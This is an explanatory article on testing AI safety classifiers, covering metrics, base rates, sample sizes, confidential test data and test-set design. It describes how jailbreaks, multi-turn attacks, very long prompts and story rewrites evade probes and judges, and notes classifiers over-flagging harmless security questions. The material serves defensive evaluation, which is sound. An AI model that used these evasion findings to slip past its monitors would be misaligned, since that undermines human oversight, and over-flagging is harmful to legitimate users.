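# Testing AI safety classifiers when the test data are confidential or unlike real use

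## What safety classifiers do and why their test data are a problem

A safety classifier is a model that labels a text, an exchange between a user and an AI system, or the internal state of such a system as harmful or acceptable. Companies that offer chatbots run safety classifiers alongside the model that writes the answers. The classifier's labels determine whether a request goes through and whether the user sees the answer. Some classifiers monitor the AI system's own behavior and flag, for example, an agent that copies private data without being asked. Practitioners also call safety classifiers guardrail models, filters, probes or monitors, depending on their form. The conference proceedings *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) report that most chat applications now use them, and warn developers to plan for both harmful content labeled acceptable and acceptable content labeled harmful.

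Developers test a classifier by running it on examples whose correct labels they know and counting the errors. With safety classifiers, developers often cannot show the examples to anyone else, so outsiders cannot check the count. The examples also often differ from the inputs the classifier receives in use, so even a correct count may not show how well it performs there.

### The forms in use

An input filter examines a request before the main model answers it. Blocking a request at this point also saves the cost of generating an answer, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a small, fast "topical" classifier that does this job among others. It scans the prompts and answers in every conversation and forwards any that touch on biological, chemical or cyber risks.

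An output filter examines what the main model has produced. It catches cases that an input filter cannot, because an innocent-looking request sometimes yields a harmful answer. OpenAI checks the output of its video generator, Sora 2, step by step during generation and blocks unsafe results in real time, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

A probe works on activations, the numbers that the main model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and averages the results into one number. The main model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation. Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments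 behind them.

The remaining form is a language model used as a judge. It is given a written policy along with the content and reasons about the policy to reach a verdict, whereas a traditional classifier is not given the policy and must infer it from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's judge, Safety Reasoner, has been in production since at least 2025. Judges suit new harms for which few examples exist, but they can take a lot of compute. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total compute for safety reasoning. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the open version of its judge.

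Developers chain these forms together because of the expense. On Astra, the topical classifier selects what goes to the judge. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic before a stronger classifier gives the verdict. Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of cases where their probe was least certain to a language model and got a lower error rate than with either alone, though the error bars were wide. Testing one stage therefore does not give the error rate of the whole system. A first stage can raise many false alarms if a later stage clears them, but it must have few misses, because those never reach a later stage.

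### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score for each item, higher for items that look more harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every item that scores above it. Four quantities then describe how things stand:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags.
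- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, whatever the classifier does.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. A threshold, together with the recall and false positive rate it produces, is called an operating point. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

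The AUC is a poor guide to how a classifier performs at any particular threshold. Suppose a tenth of the acceptable items score above every harmful item and the rest score below them all. The AUC is then a fairly high 0.90. But if the developer can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of acceptable items, the threshold must be above every harmful item's score, so recall is zero.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) report recall, the share of harmful items caught, at a fixed false positive rate because they say deployed classifiers often need false positive rates below 1%. When their safety classifier reasoned before answering, it caught 76.9% of harmful items at its default threshold, averaged over nine benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 15.3% of acceptable ones. Tightening the threshold to a 1% false positive rate cut recall to 13.8%. Without reasoning, the classifier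 had lower overall accuracy but 40.0% recall at the 1% rate, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the worse classifier for a deployment that needs that rate.

Developers need separate data for choices like this, so they divide their labelled examples into three parts. They train the classifier on the training data and use the validation data to make the remaining choices, such as the threshold. They use the test data, also called a held-out test set, only to measure performance. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, then used validation data to pick the best version and set its threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. When they then measured performance on the test data, another of the 100 versions often did much better than the one they had picked. If they had picked by test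 score, they would have reported the better figure, but part of it would have been luck.

### What the base rate does to precision

If a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5% will flag 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 5,000 of the harmless ones. Only 95 of its roughly 5,095 flags are right, so its precision is about 2% despite its high recall and low false positive rate.

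Now run the same classifier on a test set that is half harmful and half acceptable. Precision is 99.5%. Nothing about the classifier has changed. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, the formula is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

and when b is tiny, the false alarms swamp everything else. The table applies the formula to two public test sets as well, using the proportions that Artificial Analysis gives for them. XSTest consists of 450 hand-written prompts, 200 of them unsafe; ToxicChat consists of prompts that real people typed into a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic.

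| Mix of items | Base rate | Correct flags per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half test set | 50% | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| Same mix as XSTest | 44% | 422,222 | 2,778 | 99.3% |
| Same mix as ToxicChat | 7% | 66,500 | 4,650 | 93.5% |
| The service above | 0.01% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

Published results show the effect too. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tests three classifiers on 5,761 harmful prompts and only 600 harmless ones. On this test set, Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, reaches a precision of 99.3%, while missing about a quarter of the harmful prompts and flagging 4.8% of the harmless ones. If its error rates stayed the same but only one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, it would raise about 48,000 false alarms and about 74 correct flags per million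 exchanges, a precision of around 0.15%.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall and a common headline figure for guardrail models, inherits the same dependence on the mix. Recall, the false positive rate and the AUC do not, because the number of harmful items relative to acceptable ones drops out of them. That makes them better figures to carry from a test to a deployment, but only if the harmful and acceptable items in the test resemble those in use. (The ROC curve has its own way of flattering a classifier when acceptable items dominate: 0.5% looks like nothing on the plot, and it is 5,000 people.)

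### Reasons for keeping test data confidential

A confidential test set is a held-out test set whose items the tester withholds from classifier developers, the public or both. When the items come from real traffic, the obvious reason to withhold them is the privacy of users, who tell chatbots about their illnesses, their employers and sometimes their crimes. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini traffic from which Google had removed personal details. Removing those details helps protect users, but the circumstances described in a long conversation can still identify its author, and removing enough to make the conversation publishable may change the text that the classifier has to judge.

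Another reason to keep test data confidential is that they can be dangerous. A good test item for a classifier against biological weapons is a request, or worse an answer, that would help someone build one. OpenAI developed three detailed scenarios to test its safeguards, each with its own pathogen and type of attacker. It withholds them as information hazards but shows them to selected third parties. Prompts that get past the filters are also hazardous, because they are very useful to both testers and attackers for as long as they work.

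Testers cannot legally possess some of the material that classifiers are meant to detect. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, with narrow exceptions, so even a company that builds a filter against it cannot simply collect examples.

Another problem is contamination, the presence of test items or near copies of them in a classifier's training data. A classifier can label a memorised item correctly without being able to label a new one. Anything on the open web may end up in training data, and language models used as judges are trained on a great deal of web text. The clearest recent example comes from a test of hacking skill, where contamination works the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known software flaws. The company worried about contamination, so it then built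 an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

Finally, labelled data are worth money. OpenAI calls gathering enough examples time-consuming and costly. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM paid people from diverse backgrounds to label unwanted content for its Granite Guardian classifiers. A firm that shares its labelled data gives competitors material to train on. For the public, this is the weakest reason for secrecy, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a firm has this reason or a better one.

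### How test data differ from real use

A classifier's deployment distribution is the mix of inputs it receives in real use. Distribution shift is any difference between that mix and the data used to train or test the classifier. Arithmetic can correct for a difference in base rate, but there is no formula for correcting the other differences.

Test prompts differ by source in ways that a simple model can detect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows that such a model can tell which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with about 96% accuracy. Because of these differences, a threshold chosen on one dataset can produce many more false alarms on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. They set its threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection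 of instructions. The same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model that the detector was protecting.

Test items drawn from real traffic can also differ from typical use, because testers choose which items to include. For example, OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks, which test its chat models, from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. It warns that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent average production traffic.

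Testers have barely begun to evaluate safety classifiers in languages other than English. According to IBM Research, GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, was the first independent benchmark of guardrail models to go beyond English. It added French, German, Italian and Spanish, but most of the world's languages are still missing. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results in 14 languages, but these measure how well the models answer exam questions, and OpenAI cautions that they do not directly assess classification. At its highest reasoning effort, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. It probably also judges harmful content less accurately in Yoruba, but these results cannot confirm that.

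Prompt length can matter even more. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 9.98% of short attacks, but 87.88% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of computer code. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed this failure.

Attackers also keep adapting after a test set is finished, so a good score on known jailbreaks is weak evidence of how well a classifier will catch new ones. The probe that the same team selected for further study missed 8.58% of plain short attacks and 2.41% of those disguised with known jailbreaks, but 42.46% when a language model had rewritten each attack as a story. The researchers suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors, but hardly for a gap of that size.

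For the most serious harms, there may be almost no real examples to collect. Presumably few people have tried to build a pandemic pathogen with a chatbot's help, and those who did may not have been caught. To test its misuse monitor, OpenAI combined borderline cases from production traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in production. Experts in biology and cybersecurity validated the examples. Their approval is good evidence that the labels are right, but much weaker evidence that the examples resemble what a real attacker would write.

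### The most realistic data are the hardest to share

Live traffic has the right languages, lengths and base rate, but it contains a lot of other people's confidential information. Records of actual attackers show what misuse looks like, so publishing them would teach others how to do it. The data that testers can publish without much worry are mostly hand-written, synthetic or old, and therefore less like real use. ToxicChat is a partial exception because its prompts came from real people, but they were using a demo in or before 2023, and today's agents receive longer and stranger inputs.

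Outsiders cannot tell why two of OpenAI's own tests give different comparisons of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and Safety Reasoner. On a public moderation dataset from 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b has an F1 score of 82.9% and Safety Reasoner 82.8%. On a confidential internal set, where an item counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy supplied, OpenAI reports 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The internal set may be closer to real use and so reveal a difference that the public set does not. Or Safety Reasoner may have had an advantage because OpenAI had trained it to match its own experts' judgements on tasks of this kind. Nobody can decide between these explanations without access to the items, or at least a trustworthy way to run other classifiers on them. The organisers of the TREC spam track, a public evaluation of spam filters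 that began in 2005, arranged such a way for private e-mail.

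## Deciding what the test must show and how large it must be

Before collecting any items, a tester should write down the claim that the test has to support, precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. For example:

> Among the English messages that users send to the public chat service, version 3.2 of the filter, at a threshold of 0.87, flags at most 0.1% of acceptable messages and at least 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Acceptable messages are those that version 7 of the usage policy allows.

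### What the claim has to fix

The version has to cover everything that affects the score, including the language model that a probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying language model without changing the probes or thresholds. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 cut recall from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who monitored only the AUC would have missed these failures.

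The policy determines which items count as harmful. If the developer built the classifier to block questions about lock-picking but the labellers consider them harmless, the test will count intended blocks as false alarms. The claim must also specify the population of inputs, here English messages to one service, because the classifier's error rates can differ on other inputs.

A test can count errors per message, exchange, account or whole agent run, and error rates differ a lot between these units. *DreamGuard* (2026), which tests guardrails for AI agents, counts a run as flagged if the guardrail flags any step in it. A guardrail that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless steps, with independent errors, would wrongly flag 22% of harmless 50-step runs. Miss rates, by contrast, can fall when results are combined. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) checks each action against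 23 rules and counts a hazardous action as missed only if none of the rules triggers a flag. A model can therefore miss many individual violations and still stop most hazardous actions.

The operating point should depend on the consequences of each type of error. A false alarm that sends a message to a second classifier uses a little computing time, while one that suspends an account may lose a customer. Artificial Analysis recommends that consumer chat services prioritize letting harmless content through and tolerate a few misses, and that clinical tools prioritize catching harmful content and tolerate some false alarms.

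### Average traffic and determined attackers

The example claim is about average traffic, so a tester can check it by labeling a random sample of the service's messages and counting the errors. The tester can then calculate how far the error rate in the rest of that traffic is likely to differ from the rate in the sample.

An attacker looks for a message that the classifier gets wrong and then reuses it, rather than drawing messages at random. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) states formally, for safety tests of AI models, why this is a problem, and the argument also applies to classifiers. A clean result on items from one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, because the failures may all be on inputs that are very rare in the first distribution but make up almost all of the second. An attacker who finds such inputs will mostly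 send those. Even an attacker who learns nothing is likely to succeed by persisting. If the classifier catches 95% of attempts independently, at least one of 50 attempts gets through with probability 92%.

A fixed test set can't establish that a classifier will stop a determined attacker. It can show that the classifier won't, since one that misses last year's published jailbreaks won't stop somebody who tries harder. To support a claim about determined attackers, the tester has to specify a level of effort (what skills the attackers have, how long they work, how many attempts they get and whether they see the classifier's verdicts) and then hire people to make that effort.

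Kaur counts each such campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt based on the earlier responses. Showing that attacks rarely succeed therefore takes many campaigns. If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of similar campaigns is still 45%. Kaur also asks for a positive control, which here would mean running the same kind of campaign against a classifier with a known hole. If the attackers can't find that hole, their failure against the classifier under test is weak evidence that it is robust.

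### Figures that hide the error that matters

Accuracy is the easiest figure to dismiss. When one message in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

F1 can also hide large differences in the errors classifiers make. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable messages, a classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate has an F1 score of about 0.88. A classifier with 95% recall and a 21% false positive rate has about the same score, though few services could use the two interchangeably.

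The AUC can be just as misleading on real data. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) describes the first round of the TREC spam track, in which a filter called dspam-toe had an AUC of 0.992 on the public e-mail collection and another, kidSPAM1, had 0.985. When the thresholds were set so that each filter misfiled 0.1% of legitimate mail, dspam-toe missed 88.8% of the spam and kidSPAM1 missed 34.9%.

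Chegini and colleagues report recall at a fixed low false positive rate, which avoids these problems because the developer first decides how many false alarms are acceptable. This measure often makes a classifier look much worse. For example, several of Shire and Kim's probes had an AUC near 0.92 but caught only about 40% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

Testers should calculate both rates by applying the actual decision rule and counting the results. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines a published guardrail whose reported false positive rate was 50%. The published code had calculated that rate by interpolating between points on the ROC curve. A direct count found 23 false alarms among 1,500 acceptable items, or 1.5%.

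A full ROC curve is useful when nobody has chosen the threshold yet, or when several services that weigh errors differently will use the same classifier. Cormack notes that when two curves cross, the better filter depends on how much each type of error matters. Once a developer has fixed the threshold, the rest of the curve is mostly useful to whoever may have to change it. Some language models used as judges return only a yes or a no, which gives a single point instead of a curve. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for a local linguistic context, solves this by using the probability of the verdict's first word as a score.

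### Classifiers that lean one way

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured false alarms and misses separately on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks. Roughly half of the items were harmful. Six general-purpose language models judged all of the items. Four dedicated guardrail models judged only the items from six of the benchmarks, because they were not built to make the moral judgements that the seventh covers. The table shows a selection of the results.

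| System | Type | Acceptable items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General-purpose | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General-purpose | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General-purpose | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Dedicated | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | Dedicated | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma | Dedicated | 3.8% | 50.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, and OLMo-2-7B missed most harmful items. Their accuracies, 53.6% and 67.8%, don't show which kind of error each model tends to make. The dedicated models all raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard's figures may overstate its performance, since its training data overlap with one of the benchmarks.

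The leanings stayed the same when Hu dropped any one benchmark, but they were less stable when the prompt changed. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the leaning in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On the moral-judgement items, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the harmful ones and flagged 3% of the acceptable ones before the swap, and missed 2% and flagged 73% after it. The version in a written claim about a judge therefore has to include the exact prompt.

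Hu's conclusion that the choice of model sets the balance between false alarms and misses seems too strong. Hu compared the models at their default decisions, but a developer who can read the probability behind each decision can also shift that balance by moving the threshold. Some of a model's tendency toward one kind of error may just come from a badly placed threshold.

To choose between classifiers, Hu uses the expected cost per item,

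cost = (1 − b)·f + b·λ·m

where b is the base rate, f the false positive rate, m the share of harmful items missed, and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. If both errors cost the same and at most 5% of items are harmful, OLMo-2-7B is the cheapest of the general-purpose models despite its misses. The formula also allows a comparison with having no classifier at all. At a base rate of 1% and equal costs, OLMo-2-7B costs 0.102 per item, while flagging nothing costs 0.01. A miss would have to cost over 21 times as much as a false alarm before running OLMo-2-7B at this setting was worthwhile.

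### How many items the claim needs

Suppose the classifier makes no false alarms on n acceptable items. If its true false positive rate were q, the chance of that would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 acceptable items with no false alarms, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for detectors of AI-written text. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 29,956 items. If none of n items causes a false alarm, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

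The tester has to fix n in advance. A tester who instead keeps adding items until the result looks good needs a different calculation.

Getting no false alarms is also hard. A classifier whose true rate of false alarms is 0.05%, half the permitted limit, has only a 22% chance of producing none on 2,995 items. Planning for some errors and collecting more items is safer. If one false alarm is allowed, supporting the 0.1% claim requires about 4,740 items.

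For recall there will nearly always be some misses, and the tester needs an interval around the observed share. The Wilson interval works well here. With observed share p, n items, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

If the classifier catches 190 of 200 harmful items, the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. This supports a claim of at least 90% recall, but not of at least 95%. The more familiar formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 92.0% to 98.0%. If the classifier catches all 200, that formula gives an interval with no width, which wrongly implies that recall is certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval's lower limit in that case is 98.1%.

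In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual formulas for confidence intervals on simulated evaluations. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller samples they did so even less often. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

A claim about each harm category needs enough items in every category. If the 200 harmful items cover ten categories equally and the classifier catches 19 of the 20 items in one category, the interval for that category runs from 76% to 99%.

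Acceptable items are usually easy to find in real traffic, though labelling 30,000 of them is expensive. Harmful items can be too rare to collect by random sampling. At a base rate of 0.01%, a tester would have to label about two million messages to find 200. Most testers therefore get their harmful items in other ways, so the interval for recall describes items like those and may not describe the harmful messages in real traffic.

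### Related items count for less

All these calculations assume independent items. Test sets often contain groups of items that somebody made from the same template, and a classifier that misses one of them is likely to miss its siblings. Kaur uses a standard correction, the design effect. With m items per template and a correlation of ρ between results within a template, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

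The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. For 200 items from 20 templates of 10, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the test provides about as much information as 36 independent items. With 36 items, the Wilson interval for 95% observed recall widens to roughly 83% to 99%, which no longer supports the claim of at least 90%. This is only a rough guide. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly when it matters, because the effective sample size is not a real count of trials.

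The effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for language models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller recommends this adjustment generally, but Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that it still gives confidence intervals that are too narrow when the test is small. A Bayesian model of the groups of questions did better.

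Writing more templates helps more than writing more items per template. With the same correlation, 200 items from 100 templates of two give about as much information as 133 independent items.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same items

A tester who wants to know which of two classifiers is better should run both on the same items. Some items are hard for both, and comparing the results item by item removes that shared difficulty from the noise. McNemar's test does this by ignoring every item on which the two classifiers agree. Suppose they give these results on 200 harmful items:

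| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 180 | 10 |
| A misses | 2 | 8 |

A catches 190 of the 200 items and B catches 182 of the same items. The comparison depends only on the 12 items that one classifier catches and the other misses. A catches 10 of these and B catches 2. If the classifiers were equally good, each of the 12 would be as likely to be caught by A as by B, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 0.039. If the tester had ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from separate samples, the probability would have been about 0.12, and the difference could easily have been mistaken for chance.

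The coin-toss calculation is the exact form of the test. Analysts often use an approximation when there are many disagreements, but when the p-value is near the usual cut-off of 0.05, the choice between the two can change whether the result counts as significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two language models on a public benchmark and reports a p-value of 0.049 with the approximation and 0.054 with the exact test.

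To compare two safety classifiers, the tester should run McNemar's test separately on harmful and acceptable items. Pooling them would let ten extra catches cancel ten extra false alarms, even if one kind of error is more serious than the other. It also helps to set both classifiers' thresholds beforehand, on validation data, to the same false positive rate. Otherwise one classifier may catch more harmful items simply because it flags more items overall.

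Testing both classifiers on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed when error rates are low. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts in each of two separate samples to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an error rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the second classifier corrects half of the first one's errors and adds none of its own, about 1,350 shared prompts give the same chance. The reduction is smaller if the second classifier adds new errors.

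McNemar's test also assumes independent items, so it overstates the evidence for a difference when items share templates. *Decision Models as Policy Gates* deals with this by resampling whole families of related cases thousands of times, using the same resampled families for both conditions it compares.

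## Collecting and labelling the test items

Once testers know how many harmful and acceptable items are needed to support the claim, they usually get them from public datasets, logs of real traffic, transcripts from red teams (people hired to attack a system), cases that experts write, or synthetic text from language models.

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Cost | Can others see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
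| Public datasets | Varies; many are old or hand-written | Common harms, mostly in English | Almost nothing | Yes, so classifiers may have trained on them |
| Logged traffic | Highest | Plenty of acceptable items, few harmful ones | Mostly labelling | Rarely, because of privacy |
| Red-team transcripts | High for attacks | Whatever the attackers tried | High | Rarely, because working attacks are hazardous |
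| Expert-written cases | Moderate | Whatever the tester asks for, including rare harms | High per item | Depends on the harm |
| Synthetic text | Often low | Very wide | Low per item | Usually, unless the content is dangerous |

Logs are the best source of acceptable items, because they contain the odd and half-finished things that people type. Testers have to search logs for the rare harmful items, and the search can bias the test. In the extreme case, a tester who looks for harmful messages only among those the current filter has flagged will measure its recall as 100%.

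Red-team transcripts tend to be biased against the classifier that was attacked. Attackers keep the attempts that worked, so the transcripts are full of items that this classifier misses. Another classifier will probably score better on them, even if the same attackers would have beaten it just as quickly. For a fair comparison, the red team should attack both classifiers or neither.

Language models can write test items on far more topics than experts have time to cover. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 published safety policies, ranging from the rules of social media platforms to the EU AI Act. Models with little or no safety training then wrote items that broke each rule and acceptable items on the same topics, more than 100,000 in total. The drawback is that the rule-breaking items may differ from what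 real rule-breakers write.

Harmful and acceptable test items should come from the same sources. If all the harmful items come from a red team and all the acceptable ones from chat logs, a classifier can score well by recognising the red team's style. This is a real risk, because a simple model can easily tell which dataset a prompt came from. Kang and colleagues reduce the risk by generating both kinds of item in the same way.

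### Nine test sets for one kind of attack

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for detecting cyber misuse on nine separate sets, four of acceptable items and five of attacks. The table gives false positive rates for the acceptable sets and miss rates for the attacks. The selected probe scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score, while the linear probe averages over the whole prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a language model used as a judge.

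| Test set | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Acceptable items flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations | 11.48% | 8.20% | 19.67% |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
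| Attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
| Short attacks with known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Short attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The ordinary short prompts are all about coding, and their user traffic comes from a different Google product than the traffic used in training. They can be used to measure how often a classifier interrupts programmers, but not how often it would interrupt people who chat about other things.

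Cybersecurity experts collected the short security questions, which include requests to explain how a famous breach happened or to check code for weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash flags these questions about 47 times as often as ordinary prompts, so its false alarms would disproportionately affect security professionals and students. The sets of acceptable security questions and conversations both seem to be small. The researchers don't report their sizes, but the selected probe's percentages are consistent with 10 false alarms on 149 questions and 7 on 61 conversations. With those counts, the 95% Wilson intervals would be roughly 4% to 12% and 6% to 22%, too wide to rank most of the classifiers.

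The multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that start innocently and become malicious. The acceptable conversations imitate this pattern but never become malicious. The two sets test whether a classifier responds to the harmful turn or just to talk of security. They can't show how real attackers spread a request over a conversation, because they follow one group's idea of how that happens.

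For the very long prompts, the researchers took coding requests from real traffic with personal data removed. They used Gemini to identify public code repositories related to each request, kept those with permissive licences, and put the request before or after the code. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the long attacks in much the same way, but started from harmful requests and placed some of them just before the last repository instead.

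This saves a lot of labelling, because each long prompt keeps the label of the short request inside it, and nobody has to read a prompt as long as several novels. It also nearly isolates the effect of length on false alarms, since the harmless requests come from the short test set. The effect of length is harder to isolate for attacks, because the long attacks use requests that appear in none of the other sets. Neither long set covers cases where the surrounding text is a user's own project or a month of conversation, or where an attacker splits a request across several files.

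Results on the long harmless prompts and the long attacks have to be read together, because a classifier can do well on one set and badly on the other. The linear probe flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, but it missed nearly every long attack because it averages over so many harmless tokens that the harmful ones barely change the result. Another design, which adds up the scores of a few top-scoring tokens, caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

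The jailbreak set is the largest collection of attacks, with 17,108 items. The researchers made it by applying a list of published jailbreaks to each of the short attacks, so it contains fewer than a thousand distinct requests and much less information than its size suggests. It shows which known jailbreaks still work. The selected probe misses fewer jailbroken attacks than plain ones, perhaps because the added text makes them easier to detect.

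Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the stories by hiding each short attack in a narrative. Rewriting can make a harmful request harmless, so an automated rater checked that each story still drew a harmful answer. The researchers had first tried a more complicated method, in which the attacking model revised its prompts after feedback, but the results were not significantly better. Each story is a single automated rewrite, so the test doesn't measure how a persistent human attacker would fare.

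Kramár and colleagues also combine the nine error rates into one weighted figure, which hides large differences among them. The probe that missed 87.88% of long attacks has a combined error of 3.53%, slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 3.71% and not much higher than the selected probe's 2.64%. Anyone choosing a classifier for long prompts would need the separate results.

### Near misses and functional tests

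The acceptable security questions are near misses, which share a topic or vocabulary with harmful items but break no rule. The acceptable prompts in XSTest are also near misses. OR-Bench is a much larger collection generated with language models. Both were designed to catch chatbots that refuse harmless requests, and both can also show whether a classifier wrongly flags such requests.

A functional test isolates one ability at a time. HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021), which tests hate speech detectors, groups short posts by the ability they test. In one group, for example, people quote hateful remarks to condemn them, and in another the hateful words are misspelled. Developers can see what to repair from the separate score for each group, which they can't do from an overall score.

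Here is an invented pair for a classifier that should flag requests to get into other people's devices:

> I've forgotten the password to my old laptop. How can I get back in?

> My flatmate won't tell me the password to her laptop. How can I get in?

Two test items can both ask how to get past a laptop's password, in mostly the same words, but differ in whose laptop it is. A tester might write 50 such pairs and count a pair as correct only if the classifier labels both items correctly. A classifier that flags every question about getting past a password would label half of the items correctly but none of the pairs.

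Failing a functional test is more informative than passing one. A classifier that can't tell the two laptop questions apart has a definite fault, but one that passes may still fail when the same facts are spread over a long conversation.

The false positive rate on near misses also differs from the rate users will experience. Suppose 1% of a service's acceptable messages are security questions like those in the Gemini test, and the rest are like its ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash would then flag about 0.44% of acceptable messages. Near misses would still account for almost a third of these false alarms, so they deserve their own test set.

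### How to label the items

Labelling starts with a written policy that defines what counts as harmful and gives borderline examples. For the laptop questions, it would have to cover cases where the user doesn't mention who owns the device. Labellers should try the policy on a small batch first, because a policy that looks clear to its author usually has gaps.

At least two people should then label each item independently, without seeing the classifier's score or each other's answers. If they disagree, a third person with more expertise decides on the label and writes down the reason, a step called adjudication. For items about chemistry, biology or cyberattacks, the first labellers also need expertise, because a lay reader can't tell a textbook question from a dangerous one.

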